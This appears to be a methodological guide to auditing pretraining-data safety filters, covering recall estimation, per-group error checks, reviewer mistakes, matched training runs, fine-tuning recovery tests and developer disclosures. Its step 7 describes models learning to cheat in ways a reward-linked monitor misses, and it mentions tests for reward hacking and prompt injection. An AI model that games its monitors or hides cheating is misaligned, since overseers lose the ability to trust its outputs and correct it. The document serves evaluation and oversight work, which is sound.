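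Finally, the auditor needs a fresh sample for the published figure. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) explains that legal teams often use one sample both to decide when to stop searching and to report the result, which biases the reported range. A developer could make the same mistake by adjusting a filter until a sample contains no harmful documents. Suppose 330,000 harmful documents remain, so a sample of 3,000 contains one on average. Each sample has a 37% chance of containing none. A developer who draws five samples has a 90% chance of getting at least one with no harmful documents, even if none of the adjustments improved the filter.

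### Step 2: Compare two labellers

Auditors can use *capture-recapture* to estimate how many harmful documents a collection contains if two labellers search it. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose people check what the labellers flagged and confirm 800 true finds for labeller A and 700 for labeller B, with 600 documents on both lists. B found 600 of A's 800 documents, or 75%. If B is equally good at finding the documents that A missed, its recall is 75% overall, and the total is 700/0.75:

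total ≈ (A's finds × B's finds) / shared finds = 800 × 700 / 600 = 933

The two labellers found 900 different documents between them, so about 33 escaped both. A's recall comes out at 600/700, or 86%.

The estimate is too low if both labellers miss the same kind of document. If there were another 500 harmful documents in everyday language that neither labeller flags, all three counts would stay the same and the estimate would still be 933, but the true total would be 1,433 and A's recall would be only 56%.

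A milder version of this problem affects almost any pair of labellers, because some documents are harder to recognise than others. Suppose there are 500 easy documents and 500 hard ones, and each labeller independently finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each finds 600, and they share 450. The formula then estimates 800 documents when there are 1,000. Applying it to each group separately gives the correct 500 for each, so an auditor who can tell which documents are hard can correct the estimate. The auditor can't estimate the size of a group in which neither labeller finds anything. The estimate can also be too high if each labeller specialises in documents that the other misses, because they then share few finds.

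Both labellers must search the same documents. O'Brien and colleagues ran their classifier only on documents that the word list had flagged, so the list had already flagged everything the classifier found. The formula would return the word list's own count, which would imply that the list had missed nothing. To check the word list, the auditor would have to run the classifier on documents that the list had not flagged.

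The choice of the second labeller matters more than the arithmetic. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, notes that a classifier that misses some content in a finished product will also miss it in the training data. It suggests using a slower, more capable model to clean the data. For instance, a developer could use the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard in the product and the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma on the data. But two labellers that learned from the same examples probably share gaps, even if one is much larger. Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found that the mistakes of leading language models become more similar as the models improve, so a word list and a language model make a better pair than two language models.

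Auditors can also look for shared blind spots by searching the corpus directly. An expert collects distinctive phrases from material that played no part in building either labeller, such as lecture transcripts or forum posts, and retrieves the kept documents that contain them. Each confirmed hit is a harmful document that the filter missed, and the auditor can look for similar documents to see whether the miss was isolated. These searches don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many harmful documents contain none of the phrases.

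Most of the work is checking which flagged documents are actually harmful. At a precision of 8.7%, people would have to read about 9,200 flagged documents to confirm 800 harmful ones.

### Step 3: Measure errors group by group

A labeller with an overall recall of 95% could still miss one topic in 20 completely. The auditor therefore needs separate error rates for each topic, language, dialect and format (such as research papers, transcripts, exam questions and source code).

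By the rule of three, if the labeller catches all of 60 known harmful documents in a group, its miss rate there is probably below 5%. Sixty documents are easy to collect for one topic, but 20 topics in 10 languages and 5 formats make 1,000 combinations, which would require 60,000 documents. An auditor can instead test each topic, language and format separately, then examine the combinations that seem most dangerous.

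Small samples also produce false alarms. If the auditor tests 20 documents in each of the 1,000 combinations, and the labeller's true recall is 95% in all of them, about 75 combinations will show three or more misses by chance. The auditor should repeat the test on new documents before concluding that any of these is a blind spot.

Over-removal needs the same treatment with harmless documents. A spot check of the pages that C4's word list removed would probably have missed the loss of African American English. If the auditor had instead drawn 30 pages in African American English and 30 in White-aligned English from the unfiltered corpus, they would have found that the list removed about 13 of the first group and 2 of the second. Someone would still have had to read the removed pages to count the mistakes, but such a large gap would have been a good reason to do so.

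To find out whether wording or format causes a gap, the auditor can present the same content in several versions and count how many verdicts change. Length is worth testing separately, because a classifier's error rate on short passages can be much lower than its error rate on long documents. For example, if a classifier scores documents in pieces, wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and removes any document with a flagged piece, it will remove about 18% of harmless documents with 20 pieces, assuming the errors are independent.

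These measurements cover only the groups that someone thought to test. Grouping the confirmed errors by vocabulary, as Dodge and colleagues did with the pages removed from C4, can reveal other groups. Once a developer knows which harmless material has become too rare, it can change the threshold for that group or, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2, give the surviving items more weight.

### Step 4: Test on real documents, and check the reviewers

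Synthetic test documents are easy to produce and their labels are known from the start, but they can be much easier to classify than real ones. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the labeller with the best score on synthetic documents made the filter worse. The main test set should therefore come from the actual corpus. Experts should label it without seeing the labeller's labels, which could influence their own.

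Experts make mistakes too, and when harmful documents are rare, even a low error rate can badly distort the result. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of one million documents from the billion-document corpus, and 1,000 of the sampled documents are harmful. The reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly call 0.5% of the harmless ones harmful. The labeller's true recall is 95%, and its errors are unrelated to the reviewers' errors.

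| True status | Documents the reviewers call harmful | Of these, flagged by the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 855 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 50 |
| Total | 5,895 | 905 |

If the reviewers' verdicts are treated as correct, the labeller's recall is 905/5,895, or 15%. It is this low because the labeller correctly passed nearly all of the 4,995 harmless documents that the reviewers wrongly flagged. If the labeller tended to flag the same harmless documents as the reviewers, its measured recall would be higher, but that wouldn't be evidence that it found more harmful ones.

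The most effective remedy is to have a second reviewer check every document the first called harmful. If the second reviewer had the same error rates and judged independently, they would confirm 810 harmful documents and only 25 harmless ones, and measured recall would be 92%. Real reviewers often misjudge the same difficult documents, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

An auditor can also correct an estimate mathematically. Let p be the true share of harmful documents, s the share of them that reviewers recognise, and f the share of harmless documents that reviewers wrongly call harmful. The reviewers will then call a share q of all documents harmful:

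q = ps + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

If reviewers call 2% of the documents just below the threshold harmful, with s = 90% and f = 0.5%, the true share is about 1.7%. The correction works well there, but it is less reliable among the low-scoring documents. Almost none of those are harmful, so q and f are nearly equal, and a small error in f changes the estimate by a large proportion. If the auditor has overestimated f by 0.1 percentage points, the estimate can leave out harmful documents amounting to 0.11% of 889 million, or about a million.

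To estimate s and f, a panel of senior experts can relabel some of the documents, including some that the first reviewers called harmless. The panel's labels are still opinions about which documents count as harmful under a written policy, and they cannot reveal a gap in the policy itself.

### Step 5: Train small models with and without the filter

The number of documents a labeller misses doesn't determine how much a model learns from them. A developer can measure this by training small models that differ only in their training data.

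O'Brien and colleagues' experiment is a good template. They compared models with the same architecture, trained on the same number of tokens. They also trained the models long enough to aim for 50% accuracy on the public version of WMDP-Bio, because if the unfiltered model had never learned the subject, even a useless filter would have appeared to work perfectly.

The developer also has to decide what replaces the removed documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which filtered out text about AI to see how it affects a model's behaviour, replaced flagged documents with random ones from the rest of the corpus. This is simple, but it lowers the share of any subject that the filter removes heavily. In the last stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues used documents that the word list flagged but the classifier cleared. This kept the share of scientific text similar, so a drop in the model's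 knowledge of weapons-related biology is less likely to come from a general shortage of science.

An unfiltered model alone is not a sufficient comparison. Three others would help to explain the result.

| Training data | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| The same number of documents removed at random | Whether the model got worse just because it lost data |
| The filtered data, plus a random 5% of the confirmed harmful documents that the filter removed | Whether a few scattered misses matter |
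| The filtered data, plus all confirmed harmful documents on one topic | Whether a blind spot matters |

If restoring a random 5% raises the model's score noticeably, the misses already in the data probably matter as well.

Small differences can easily be noise. O'Brien and colleagues' corrected multiple-choice test had 868 questions. At 35% accuracy, chance variation in the choice of questions gives a standard error of

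√(0.35 × 0.65 / 868) = 1.6 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two models is up to about 2.3 points, so a gap of 3 points is weak evidence that the models differ. Repeating each training run several times would also show how much the result depends on the random starting parameters and the order of the data.

Small models can show that a filter fails. They cannot prove that it will work for a much larger model.

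### Step 6: Test the finished model with independent material

The finished model needs a test that the labeller did not help to create, unlike some of the test documents in *DETER*. Ideally, experts who have not seen the labeller's training examples would write the questions from other sources.

An audit should report a separate score for each topic. WMDP-Bio covers six, including work with viral vectors (viruses that carge genes into cells) and methods for modifying viruses. Suppose the topics had equal numbers of questions and a filter missed one topic entirely. A model that scored 43% on that topic and guessed on the rest would average 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With about 145 questions per topic, the 43% would still be clearly above chance.

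A model may also fail a question because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to answer. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this when it reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights. It recommended reporting refusal rates before and after fine-tuning and stating which failures were refusals. OpenAI then published results for a version it had trained only to stop refusing, which makes it easier to distinguish refusals from missing knowledge.

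Fine-tuning can reveal knowledge that a model still has but does not normally show. The easiest test uses text unrelated to the removal target. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on weapons-related biology did not change, but the scores of models protected only by circuit breaking quickly recovered. Since the articles were not about weapons, the recovered knowledge must have been in the model already.

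The next test trains the model on material from the removal target. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens of research papers and ran the attack four times, updating all the parameters in two runs and a small added set in the other two. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which is little compute compared with pretraining.

Such a test is harder to interpret because the model learns new facts from the papers. To separate learning from recovery, the auditor can fine-tune the model on some facts and test it on others that cannot be inferred from them. If the model improves on facts absent from the fine-tuning text, it probably contained them before fine-tuning. The auditor can use the unfiltered small model from step 5 to see how much of that improvement comes from adapting to the style of the questions.

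Failing to draw out a model's knowledge does not prove that the model lacks it. METR made seven recommendations for bringing out more of gpt-oss-120b's abilities, and OpenAI adopted five. Following one of them, OpenAI fine-tuned the model on material closer to ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, by using protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes.

The developer should also decide in advance which result would count as a failure. After METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical capability but did not share them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a score was close to the limit.

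### Step 7: Keep one monitor out of training

If a monitor's flags affect the reward during reinforcement learning, they are poor evidence of how the model behaves, because training can favour misbehaviour that the monitor misses, as in Ward and colleagues' arithmetic game. A developer can look for such misbehaviour with a second monitor whose flags don't affect training.

People should regularly read a sample of the outputs that the second monitor flags and the first passes, because these are the most informative. They should also read some outputs that neither monitor flagged, because both may miss the same problems. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, even judges not used in training became less accurate on the trained models' outputs. A second monitor of a different type, such as a program that checks which files the model changed, is less likely to lose accuracy in the same way.

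A developer that uses the second monitor to guide training or choose which model to release needs another monitor for the final assessment, even if the second monitor was kept out of the reward. Suppose the developer trains ten versions of a model that all cheat equally often but in different ways, and the monitor cannot detect one of these ways. If the developer releases the version with the fewest flags, it will release the one whose cheating the monitor misses. Stopping training early or adjusting the penalty in response to the monitor's results has a similar effect.

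The warning in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* also applies to the finished product, which should not depend on the training monitor alone. A behaviour that the monitor missed during training is likely to get past it again in use.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

O'Brien and colleagues' review found that large developers say little about their pretraining filters. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "considerable safety filtering" of the data for Google's open model. For GPT-5, OpenAI says it used its Moderation API (a service that detects harmful content) and safety classifiers.

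The documentation for gpt-oss is typical. OpenAI says it filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biology, by reusing the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes these filters only as relying on the Moderation API and safety classifiers. It also says that filtering cannot deal with nuanced harms that depend on context, and that most of the effective safeguards come after pretraining. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets, but a reader cannot tell from this which biology remained or whether the dangerous part was removed.

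METR's review gave outsiders a closer look at OpenAI's safety testing, but it did not assess the filter. OpenAI limited METR to recommending better tests that OpenAI could complete within 14 business days, and adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change. Because gpt-oss has public weights, anyone can carry out most of step 6, but without an unfiltered version, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the result is due to the filter.

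The American company Reflection published the weights of its model Beam and a technical report in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists the categories of content that the company filtered and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. It also describes outside companies' tests of the finished model for prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that the model reads), reward hacking and hacking ability.

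Moonshot published scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the removal of security material, which is a more useful disclosure, although outsiders cannot check it. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison. However, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. If both versions started from K3, they shared everything it had already learned about security, and the difference in their scores reflects only the filtering of the later data.

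Academic projects are more open. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that its word list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for the next stage, and that it favoured recall over precision. These figures measure how much text the filter removed, but a filter can remove 9% of a corpus and still miss most of its target. O'Brien and colleagues went further by publishing their code, training data and models, including the model trained on unfiltered data. Other researchers can therefore sample the kept documents, run a second labeller on them and repeat the tests. They must register to get the weapons-related papers behind the word list, which is a reasonable precaution and does not prevent an audit.

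A labeller also has to run on all the data it is supposed to cover. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. These classifiers guard a model in use rather than filter training data, but a training filter could have the same gap. If a labeller with 95% recall runs on only 90% of the data, and the target is spread evenly, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

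### What a filter report should state

A developer can publish the following without revealing the dangerous documents themselves:

- the written policy, or a summary of it, and who wrote it
- every stage of the filter, its threshold, and any data on which it did not run
- how much data the filter removed, by subject and language, and what replaced it
- recall as a range, with the number of harmful documents behind it and the method of sampling
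- misses and false positives for each group tested, with the number of documents in each
- who labelled the test documents, and how often they disagreed
- the results of matched models trained with and without the filter
- which tests of the finished model used material that the labeller had helped to select
- which monitors influenced training or the choice of the final model, and which did not
- what outsiders were able to examine, and what the developer could stop them from publishing
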